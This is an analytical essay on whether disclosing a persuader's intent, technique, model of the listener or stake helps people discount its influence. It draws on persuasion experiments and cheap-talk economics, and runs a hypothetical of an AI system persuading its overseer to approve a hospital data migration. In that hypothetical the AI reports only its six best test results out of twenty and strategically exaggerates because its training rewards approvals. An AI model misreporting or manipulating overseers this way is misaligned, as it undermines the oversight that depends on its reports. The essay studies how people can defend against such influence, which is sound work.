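# What a disclosure must reveal to constrain a better-informed persuader

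## What a listener needs in order to discount an influence

Disclosure is a common remedy for one-sided persuasion. Many countries require advertisers to label their advertisements and financial advisers to tell clients about commissions, on the theory that people who know about an influence can allow for it. That theory is less convincing when the persuader understands the listener better than the listener understands themselves. AI systems may come to understand their human supervisors that well, and the supervisors have to rely partly on what the systems tell them.

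Suppose an AI system proposes a plan to move a hospital's patient records to new servers over a weekend. An overseer, a person who must approve, correct or stop the system, puts the chance that the plan is safe at 40%. After talking to the system for twenty minutes, she puts it at 70%. She approves any plan above 60%, so the conversation has changed her decision. She needs to work out how much of the 30-point rise she should keep.

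When the overseer moved from 40% to 70%, her odds that the plan is safe rose from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5. Under Bayes' rule, that factor should equal the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing this conversation if the plan is safe divided by the probability of hearing it if the plan is unsafe. If the ratio really is 3.5, she should keep all 30 points of the increase. If it is 1.5, the odds should have risen only to even, so she should keep ten points, stop at 50% and reject the plan. If the system would have talked just as well about an unsafe plan, the ratio is 1 and she should go back to 40%. She might even have to finish below 40%, for instance if a safe plan would have produced a test result that the system never mentioned.

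The unwarranted shift is the part of the overseer's change of mind that the evidence does not justify, which is 20 points if the true ratio is 1.5. To discount an influence is to remove the unwarranted shift and keep the rest. She cannot work out its size from her own change of mind, because the ratio depends on what the system would have told her about an unsafe plan, and she heard only one conversation. If she keeps only the reasons she can put into words, she could also lose real information. Cunningham (2012), in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*, argues that people's automatic judgments draw on information that their deliberate reasoning cannot reach directly, so someone who reflects on a first impression has to extract a signal from it. For example, the overseer may have picked up something real in the way the system answered a question about backups, even if she cannot say what it was.

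A simpler response is blanket scepticism, which means giving less credence to everything a source says, true or false. Suppose the overseer has two conversations about two plans, and each raises her confidence in the plan from 40% to 70%. The evidence justifies the full 70% in one case and no change in the other. If she takes both conversations at face value, she is right once and 30 points out once. If she halves every shift, she ends up at 55% both times and is 15 points out twice. Halving removes half the system's persuasive effect, but her total error is still 30 points, and she now rejects a plan she had good reason to approve. With three sound conversations for every empty one, halving would double her total error from 30 points to 60. Halving does better if errors are squared, which gives large misses more weight. It then helps in the even mix and breaks even at three to one. By either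 measure, the value of scepticism depends on how often the source is right, which the overseer also does not know.

### Four things the system could disclose

With intent disclosure, the listener learns that the persuader is trying to change her mind and in which direction. In the hospital case, the system would tell the overseer that it had been arguing for approval throughout.

Technique disclosure explains how the persuasion works. For example, the system might tell the listener that it ran twenty tests on the plan and described only the six with the best results.

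With listener-model disclosure, the persuader reveals what it believes about the listener and how it expects her to react. Here the system would report that it believes she is nervous about downtime and easily reassured by precedent, and that it had predicted a rise of about 25 points from mentioning a similar move at another hospital.

Stake disclosure covers what the persuader gains or loses from the listener's decision. For example, the system's training might reward it for every plan an overseer approves and give it nothing for the others.

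All of these go beyond an identity label, which discloses only that the speaker or the content is artificial, a fact the overseer already knew.

### The conditions for a correction

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke published *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, a review of how people try to undo unwanted influences on their judgments. They argue that a person can successfully correct for an influence only if she is aware of it, is motivated to correct it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control over her response to adjust it.

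Knowing about an influence is often not enough to correct for it. In a passage that Econlib (2010) reprinted, Wilson and Brekke survey experiments in which researchers warned people about a bias or drew their attention to it. Some warnings removed the bias, some led people to correct too little or too much, and some had no effect. Their example of overcorrection is priming, in which researchers bring an idea to someone's mind before she makes a judgment. People who have kindness on their minds tend to rate another person as kinder than they normally would. When they realise that the thought came to them for arbitrary reasons, they often overcorrect and rate the person as less kind than they normally would. Priming experiments of that era have since replicated poorly, so the example is more useful as an illustration of overcorrection than as a measurement of it.

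The Econlib post adds that economists would be more inclined to count a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence for human rationality. Errors in both directions can cancel out across a crowd, but not for one overseer reviewing a single plan.

The four disclosures bear on Wilson and Brekke's conditions unevenly:

| Condition | What could supply it | What the overseer still lacks |
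|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the influence | Intent disclosure | Which parts of the conversation moved her |
| Motivation to correct | Stake disclosure, which gives her a reason for suspicion | Time and energy to act on the suspicion |
| Direction of the influence | Intent or stake disclosure: both point towards approval | Whether her own caution has already offset it |
| Size of the influence | Technique and listener-model disclosure, in part | A way to combine them |
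| Control over her response | None of the four | The control itself |

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the size of the unwarranted shift, which is the difference between how far the overseer moved and how far the evidence should have moved her. She needs both technique disclosure and listener-model disclosure to estimate it. Technique disclosure helps her judge what the evidence is worth. Once she knows that the system picked the best six results out of twenty, she can ask how often an unsafe plan would also yield six good results. If the answer is nearly always, the likelihood ratio for those results is close to 1. If the system discloses its prediction that the precedent would lift her by 25 points, she learns what moved her but not whether the precedent was good evidence, and the prediction may stop holding once she has heard it. Disclosing a stake gives her only a rough hint about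 size, because she would also have to know how strongly the reward distorts what the system tells her.

More information does not obviously give a listener control over her beliefs. *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* quotes Wilson and Brekke on an assumption that goes back to Descartes, that people first understand a claim and then freely decide whether to accept it. If that is right, a listener who has the facts can always correct for the influence. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, on whose work Wilson and Brekke drew, argued that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and reject it only by a later effort. If Gilbert is right, a disclosure at the end of a conversation would arrive after the overseer already held the belief. She could still control the number she writes on the approval form, and write 50% while feeling 70% sure. That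 may be enough for today's decision, but she will carry the feeling into her next conversation with the system.

She also has to believe the disclosures, which come from the same system. If its account of the twenty tests were false, that account would be another influence she had to discount.

### Understanding a person better than she understands herself

In a modest sense, a persuader understands a person better than she understands herself if it predicts her traits or her reactions more accurately than she does. It may be able to predict one but not the other. A system might correctly predict that the overseer is more cautious than she believes, yet be unable to predict which sentence will change her mind. Or it might have learned from past conversations that precedents persuade her, without having learned anything about her character.

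*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared how well a computer model and Facebook friends judged the personality traits of 86,220 volunteers, who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model used the pages the volunteers had "liked" on Facebook, and the friends filled in a questionnaire about them. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56 and the friends' judgments at 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed ten Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user at the time had about 227.

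The researchers scored the model against the volunteers' descriptions of themselves, so no judge could do better than the volunteers on that measure. The correlation of 0.56 therefore cannot show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, although these figures are often taken to mean that. It also leaves more than two thirds of the variation between people unexplained. The evidence for the claim comes from another part of the work, where Youyou and colleagues predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's judgments predicted some of these outcomes better than the volunteers' own ratings did. So the claim holds for some outcomes, among volunteers with a Facebook history, and it is about traits. The experiment did not test whether the model could predict how anyone would respond to an argument.

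Even a mediocre model of a person can put her at a disadvantage if she does not know what is in it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes an "information asymmetry" in which platforms know a great deal about people, who cannot tell what the platforms know. Listener-model disclosure would directly reduce that asymmetry.

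But a persuader can win without any special insight into its listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, each listener rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. They moved listeners 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI models moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

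Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The models had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in an average conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. However, this is a correlation between averages, and the restrictions reduced words and claims together, so the results don't establish exactly how the extra text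 affected persuasion.

The slowed models' performance weakens the case that the AI's advantage comes from modeling the listener. Slowing them did not change their underlying capacity to read a listener, yet they were then only as persuasive as the debaters (though short messages also leave less room to fit an argument to a person). Hackenburg and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that making more claims raises the chance that a listener meets the argument she is most receptive to. If so, a system that can raise every argument has less need to know in advance which one will work, and it might have little to report if it disclosed its beliefs about the overseer.

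Listeners were also poorly placed to identify the unwarranted shift themselves. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so these results describe people who received no disclosure. When the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline comes too late to help an overseer who approves the plan the same afternoon.

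### Accuracy and movement

Agreement with a policy proposal has no correct value, so experiments of this kind can measure how far people's views moved but not whether they should have. This limitation is widespread. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that most research on persuasion by language models defines it as short-term attitude change, which researchers measure with before-and-after surveys.

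A disclosure can look successful on that measure for bad reasons. One disclosure roughly halved a campaign chatbot's effect, but the overseer's two conversations show that halving an effect can leave a listener's total error unchanged. Researchers should therefore test whether a disclosure made the listener's beliefs more accurate or only made them move less. To do this, they need a persuader who is sometimes right and questions with known answers, or at least a calculation of what the evidence warrants. Discounting lowers belief in the persuader's false claims and leaves belief in its true ones roughly where the evidence puts it, whereas blanket scepticism lowers belief in both. If an overseer rejects more unsafe plans after a disclosure, researchers still have to count the safe plans that she now rejects as well.

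## Disclosing intent, with a campaign chatbot that showed its instructions

A disclosure card that British adults read on screen before chatting with a campaign chatbot roughly halved the chatbot's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the card on 1,500 people in the last week of July 2026, alongside a simpler card that disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI.

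Each participant received one of 60 policy proposals at random and rated it on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. She then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was told to persuade her with facts and evidence and to hide that goal from her. The researchers had picked proposals on which an earlier chatbot had changed people's views substantially, so the results apply to issues where this kind of persuasion works.

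Participants saw one of three versions of the page, again at random:

| Version | What participants saw | Participants | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | A plain chat window | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | A card and banner identifying the chatbot as an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Label plus instructions | The same card, with the chatbot's goal, method and instructions added | 497 | 6.3 points |

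Participants who got a card had to keep it on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner stayed above and below the chat throughout. On the fuller card, they read that the chatbot's goal was to make them support a named position, and that it had been told not to mention this during the conversation. Below that were the first part of its instructions, word for word, and a note that it would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinion.

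After adjusting for people's starting attitudes and for the policy, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the fuller card reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with either the identity label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3) or no disclosure (4.4 to 9.2). The interval runs from about a third to nearly three quarters of the 12.6-point shift, so "half" is a loose estimate. Only 79% of the people who got the fuller card remembered its contents. If the card worked only on those people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

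The identity label changed the shift by 0.06 points. A small experiment can miss a real effect, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter. They had decided in advance that 3.7 points in either direction would matter. The 90% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 2.1, well inside those limits, so any effect the label had was small.

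### Why the identity label made no difference

Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, even without a disclosure. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked afterwards, 98% of the people who had seen no disclosure said that their partner was an AI chatbot, as did 99% in each of the other groups. In the labelled group, 97.8% recalled the label, but nearly 30% of the people who had seen no label also remembered seeing one.

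That explains the result for chatbots, but labels can fail even when readers learn something new from them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans were given a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Only 31% of the readers with no label thought that an AI had written the text, compared with 94.6% of those with the AI label. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The word "expert" may have offset some suspicion of the AI.

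This may be the right result for accuracy, since Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the texts, and a sound argument is just as sound whoever wrote it. A reader would need to know what the author had left out to discount the argument properly, and disclosing that an AI wrote it doesn't reveal that.

European law nonetheless relies on disclosing identity. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As worded in the European Commission's *Article 50*, it requires companies that provide AI systems for direct use by people to make sure those people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also exempts some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* advises providers to read the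 exception for obvious cases narrowly. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the accompanying code of practice is voluntary.

A provider can meet this duty without disclosing what the chatbot is meant to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the idea for their fuller card from a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name their sponsors. The campaign chatbot might not need a label under Article 50, because 98% of people recognised it as a chatbot without one.

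### What was on the fuller card

People who read the fuller card argued back more than people who saw only the identity label. They scored 0.49 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.67) on seven-point questions such as whether they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. They also agreed more that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, by 0.62 points (0.41 to 0.83), although a typical answer was still a little above 3, on the "disagree" side of the scale. About 15% of them wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat, such as "not convinced", roughly twice the share in the other groups. They also chatted slightly longer than people who had seen no disclosure, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

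Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole, so it is hard to know which part caused this. Participants learned which position the chatbot would push, which is intent disclosure. They also learned that it would use facts, a thin technique disclosure that might even have reassured them. They probably never saw the chatbot's rule for choosing those facts, which was to lead with the most compelling evidence, because it came later in the instructions than the part on the card.

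The participants also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which is a reason to distrust it in addition to the goal itself. If the hospital's AI system openly told the overseer that it was arguing for approval, she would not have this additional reason, and the disclosure might affect her less than the card affected these participants.

Two later experiments tested some of these elements separately. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had chatbots argue with 3,208 Americans about political issues. Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present evidence selectively. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also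 learned which way their chatbot would argue.

The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference well within what chance could produce. Across both experiments, the warnings removed about 48% of the effect (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), close to what the campaign card achieved. Participants who read only the general warning did not learn whether their own chatbot was trying to persuade them, or in which direction. If they resisted about as much as people who knew both, the extra information may have added little to a general suspicion. But in the second experiment each estimate had a margin of more than three points either way, so Orchinik and Rand could easily have missed a modest benefit from disclosing the direction. People could also often work out the direction themselves once the chatbot started arguing.

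Participants in all three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups may have had some grounds for suspicion. The researchers framed every chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so anyone who noticed this knew that the campaign had an interest in their answer. The researchers do not report whether participants learned this before the chat or only from the questions afterward. The card's effect came on top of a known interest if participants learned it before, but otherwise some of the effect may have come simply from discovering that someone had an agenda.

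The chatbot's server never received information about who had read the card. The chatbot could respond to what participants wrote, but it kept concealing a goal that a third of them had already read about. This allowed a clean comparison between the groups. A persuader with information about the disclosure could have changed its approach, for instance by admitting a weakness in the policy early on to appear candid. The hospital's system would normally have that information, so the overseer might get less protection than these participants did. She would also see the disclosure every time she reviewed a plan, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

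### Whether half was the right amount to remove

Whether the card made people's views more accurate depends on how large a rise in support the evidence justified. If the evidence justified a rise of *w* points, the average listener's error was the difference between 12.6 and *w* without the card and the difference between 6.3 and *w* with it. The card therefore made the average listener more accurate if *w* was below 9.45, the midpoint of 6.3 and 12.6, and less accurate if *w* was above it.

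Nobody knows *w*. One of the three attitude questions asked whether the policy would have good consequences, which is closer to a question of fact, but the researchers had no correct answer to compare the responses with.

The researchers checked the chatbot's claims using a method from an earlier study. GPT-4o picked out 12,681 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each one from 0 to 100. It scored 95.7% of them above 50, the cutoff for accuracy. So false claims cannot explain most of the persuasion, and the card halved the effect of a chatbot whose claims were mostly accurate. If the facts were new to participants and relevant to the policy, some of the shift in their views was justified, and the card may have removed some of that justified shift too.

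But true facts can still be one-sided. The chatbot argued for all 60 proposals, some that Labour supporters tend to like and some that Conservatives do, and its accuracy was at least 83% on every one. If it can find true points in favour of almost any policy, those points are weak evidence for a particular one, like the six best test results out of twenty. How weak depends on how they compare with the points it could have found for a bad policy, and we can't learn that from the conversations alone.

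*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests persuasion on questions that come closer to having a right answer. ChatGPT, under instructions to stay truthful, tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party.

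People's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in ChatGPT's effect (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning also lowered the share who gave up the belief entirely from 34% to 22%. If the economists are right, the warning left people with less accurate beliefs, even though reduced persuasion is usually counted as a success. People who got the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, as readers of the campaign card did, so more counterarguing does not show that people are correcting well. However, a claim of party bias may stir up loyalties that a neutral statement of intent would not, so the campaign card may not have had the same effect.

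Orchinik and Rand checked for blanket scepticism by asking people how much they trusted generative AI in general. The warnings lowered that trust by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, so the researchers suggest that the warnings were targeted to some extent. But a person can still trust AI in general while dismissing good arguments from the chatbot she is using. Orchinik and Rand call for further work on whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

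A small experiment with 274 Americans hints that training can make people more discerning. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had about half of them play a language model in training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then met an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause (the scam), or steered them towards a particular hotel. The exercise cut the odds that the AI would succeed by 42%, and success rates fell for both the charity and the scam. Among the people who paid, those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $62) and less to the scam ($43 against $61). These averages cover only the people whom the AI persuaded, and Fan and colleagues report no significance test for them. The exercise also fell short of ideal discounting because it made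 people refuse the charity more often.

### Warnings that did not work on writers

Warnings failed completely in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a study that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others used an AI assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

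People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a 1-to-5 scale than those who wrote unaided. This held even among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion. The assistant also moved people more than the list of arguments did. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that about three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

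The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including fracking and the death penalty. The researchers had measured participants' views weeks earlier, so they could track how each person's views changed. They told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift in views.

The influence was about the same size in both cases, since half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of its range, close to 12.6 points out of 100. Size therefore doesn't explain why the campaign card worked and these warnings didn't. The wording may be part of the reason. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told people that the AI was biased. But the magazine describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares it to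 the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A person who expects mistakes will check whether each suggestion is true, which helps little if the suggestions are true but one-sided. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which did reduce persuasion, mentioned manipulation and selective evidence.

Timing is a less likely explanation, because Orchinik and Rand gave their warning before the conversation and it still worked. But the campaign chatbot's banner stayed on screen throughout, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions.

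The biggest difference is probably the task. In a chat, the persuader's arguments arrive as someone else's messages, and a warned person can argue against them. A writer with autocomplete is working on her own essay, though some of the words may be the AI's. Williams-Ceci suggests that writing something biased could itself change the writer's mind, for example because people infer their views from what they have written. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and a person who believes that has no reason to correct for its influence, even if she remembers the warning.

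*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, found another way influence can get past a warning. It reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant offered. A careful writer could therefore reject every bad suggestion and still end up with a slanted essay, because she never considered the points the assistant left out. The hospital overseer would face the same problem if she wrote her safety review with the help of the system whose plan she was reviewing. Knowing that the system's goal was to get her approval might make her read its sentences more critically, but she would still have to think of the missing risks herself.

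## Disclosing a stake to a perfect reasoner, with an adviser of known bias

The people who read the campaign card had to guess how far the chatbot's goal had distorted its case. But even a listener who knows exactly what her adviser wants and reasons perfectly can't recover everything the adviser knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, an economics paper about advice the listener can't check.

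Jiang (2025) works through the standard version of their model in the lecture slides *Module 4*. The adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The adviser sends her any message it likes, and she picks a number. She wants to match the true number, and her loss is the square of her error. The adviser wants her to pick the true number plus *b*, and its loss is the square of the distance between her pick and that target. Both know *b*, so the stake disclosure is complete.

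Suppose the hospital's AI system knows what share of the patient records can safely move this weekend. The overseer wants to move exactly that share, and moving too few is as bad as moving too many. The system wants her to move 5 percentage points more than is safe, so *b* is 1/20.

She cannot correct for the system's bias by subtracting 5 points from its report, because the system can add back any fixed amount it predicts she will subtract. Suppose 40% of the records can safely move and the system's goal is for her to move 45%. If it predicts that she will subtract 5 points, it reports 50%, and she moves 45%. If she anticipates this and subtracts 10, it reports 55%, and she moves 45% again. She still ends up 5 points too high, so she has a reason to subtract more, and the system has a reason to exaggerate more.

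### What the overseer can still learn

This escalation stops only when the system's reports become vague. Economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. Crawford and Sobel found that in every equilibrium of their model, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.)

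A listener who learns only the range does best by picking its midpoint. At the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would move the boundary. Its target there, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which requires each range to be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

With *b* at 1/20, each range is 0.2 wider than the one before it. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 if the first has a width of 0.133, which puts the cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. Four would not fit, because even if the first had almost no width, the others would have widths of at least 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. In general, *N* ranges fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

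| The system's message | Share that can safely move | Share the overseer moves | Her typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A few" | 0% to 13.3% | 6.7% | 3.8 points |
| "Some" | 13.3% to 46.7% | 30% | 9.6 points |
| "Most" | 46.7% to 100% | 73.3% | 15.4 points |

The typical miss here is the square root of the average squared error. The system has no reason to lie about the range. If 40% of the records can safely move, the system prefers that she move 45%. If it says "some", she moves 30%, which is 15 points below what it prefers. If it says "most", she moves 73.3%, which is 28 points above, so it truthfully says "some".

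The advice cuts the overseer's average squared error from 0.083 to about 0.016, and her typical miss from 29 points to 13. She learns least when the news is good, because "most" covers more than half of all the possibilities.

Within each range she is too high as often as she is too low, so on average the system gains none of its 5 points. Her belief is exactly what the message warrants, but a gullible overseer, who moved whatever share the system named, would do better. The system would name a figure 5 points above the truth, and her squared error would be at most 0.0025, less than a sixth of the perfect reasoner's. The system would do better too. But a perfect reasoner can't make herself gullible. On hearing 45%, she would work out that the true figure was 40% and move 40%, and the system would predict this.

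The same arithmetic for other stakes, always taking the equilibrium with the most ranges, gives these errors:

| Stake *b* | Number of ranges | Perfect reasoner's squared error | Gullible listener's squared error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

At a stake of 1/4 or more, only one range fits, so the adviser communicates nothing and the listener's error stays the same.

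A gullible overseer does well in this table only because the adviser's preferred outcome depends on the truth. A system that aimed to get as many records moved as possible would tell a gullible overseer 100% every time. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from that system either, because it would always send whichever message led her to move the most records. A system rewarded for every approval, whatever the risk, is more like this one than like a system that aims for 5 extra points.

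These figures are also the best the overseer can hope for. The model always has another equilibrium in which the system says nothing useful and the overseer ignores it. Jiang notes that both sides do better on average with more ranges, but that doesn't guarantee they will coordinate on the most informative equilibrium.

### When the listener does not know the stake

If the overseer doesn't know the system's stake, she will doubt even an honest system. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied financial analysts whose interests might or might not match those of the investors who read their reports. They found that if investors are at all unsure whether those interests match, analysts cannot reveal everything they know.

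To see why, suppose the system is equally likely to have no stake or to want the overseer to move 5 percentage points more than is safe. If it always reported the share it wanted her to move, a report of 45% could mean that either 45% or 40% was safe, so she would move 42.5%. A system with no stake that knew 45% was safe would then have to exaggerate to get her to move 45%, and once such systems exaggerate too, she has to discount reports further. In Morgan and Stocken's model, analysts end up using broad categories, much like the rankings that brokers publish.

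They also found that under certain conditions an analyst with no conflict can credibly pass on bad news, but never good news. As an extreme example, suppose half of all systems have no stake and the other half have a stake in moving as many records as possible. If the system reports that only 30% can safely move, the overseer can believe it, because a system with a stake would never report so low a figure. A high report is ambiguous, since it could come from a system with no stake and good news, or from a system with a stake, whatever the true figure. Weighing these possibilities, she believes any figure below 58.6% exactly but never moves more than 58.6%, even when a system with no stake knows that 90% would be safe.

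Disclosing the stake helps her in this case. She can believe the honest systems completely and ignore the others, which cuts her average squared error from 0.057 to 0.042.

But disclosure can also leave the listener worse informed. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares advisers who must disclose their bias with advisers who need not. In many situations, both adviser and listener do better without mandatory disclosure, because an adviser with a larger bias can communicate more precisely when the listener doesn't know about it. When advisers may lean in opposite directions, the less biased ones may also communicate more precisely without disclosure.

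Suppose the system wants the overseer to move either 30 percentage points more of the records than is safe or 30 points fewer, with equal chances. If she knows which, she learns nothing from its messages, because the stake of 0.30 is above 1/4, and her squared error is 0.083. If she doesn't know, two messages can be informative. She moves 34% of the records when she hears "low" and 66% when she hears "high". A system that leans upward says "high" whenever more than 20% can safely move, and one that leans downward says it only when more than 80% can. Her squared error falls to 0.058.

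This is because her doubt about the system's bias makes an upward-leaning system more willing to say "low". If she knew that it leaned upward, she would take "low" to mean that almost nothing could move, and she would move almost nothing. Even if the true share were zero, the system would prefer that she move 30%. Moving about half is closer to that than moving almost nothing, so it would say "high". When "low" might also come from a cautious system that had found a much larger share, she still moves 34%, which an upward-leaning system can accept when the true share is small.

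The listener in these models reasons perfectly but still loses from the disclosure, because the adviser changes its messages once it knows what she knows. Disclosure can hurt her even when the adviser can't lie. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), a listener who knows her adviser's bias becomes more suspicious of its silence, even when it is silent because it has nothing to report.

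### How much real listeners discounted

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes a laboratory experiment in which listeners guessed the value of jars of coins with help from a better-informed adviser, and were paid more for accurate guesses. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, reports the experiment in full. The experiment used 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that its value was between $10 and $30. After reading the adviser's suggestion, listeners saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

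Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate, and a note told the listener so. The others earned more when the listener guessed too high. Half of the listeners paired with these advisers learned nothing about the conflict. The other half read a note, in large bold type directly under the suggestion, saying the adviser's pay depended on how high the listener's estimate was.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
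|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but the listeners' average discount grew by only $2.67, so their estimates rose by $1.33 after a warning that should have lowered them. The rise in estimates could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the increase in discounting on the measure that Cain tested (p = 0.11). The evidence that advisers exaggerated more is stronger. They also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth, and their advice exceeded these estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it, a statistically significant difference.

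The advisers with no conflict give a rough idea of how large the discount needed to be. When the conflict was disclosed, advice was $7.68 higher than theirs, and listeners discounted it by an extra $3.75, about half of what was needed to cancel the inflation. When the conflict was hidden, advice was $3.68 higher, and listeners discounted it by an extra $1.08, or 29% of the inflation. Listeners who knew about the conflict removed a larger share of the inflation, but because the inflation was larger, $3.93 of it remained, compared with $2.60 when the conflict was hidden.

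People tended to underestimate the jars' values, and even the advisers with no conflict guessed too low on average for four of the six, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice, as Cain acknowledges in the dissertation. With the conflict disclosed, the average estimate was $18.14 and the average true value was $18.16, so the average discount was nearly perfect when measured against the true values. But individual listeners were further off, with an average error of $6.69 compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden. Their high and low guesses cancelled out in the average estimate.

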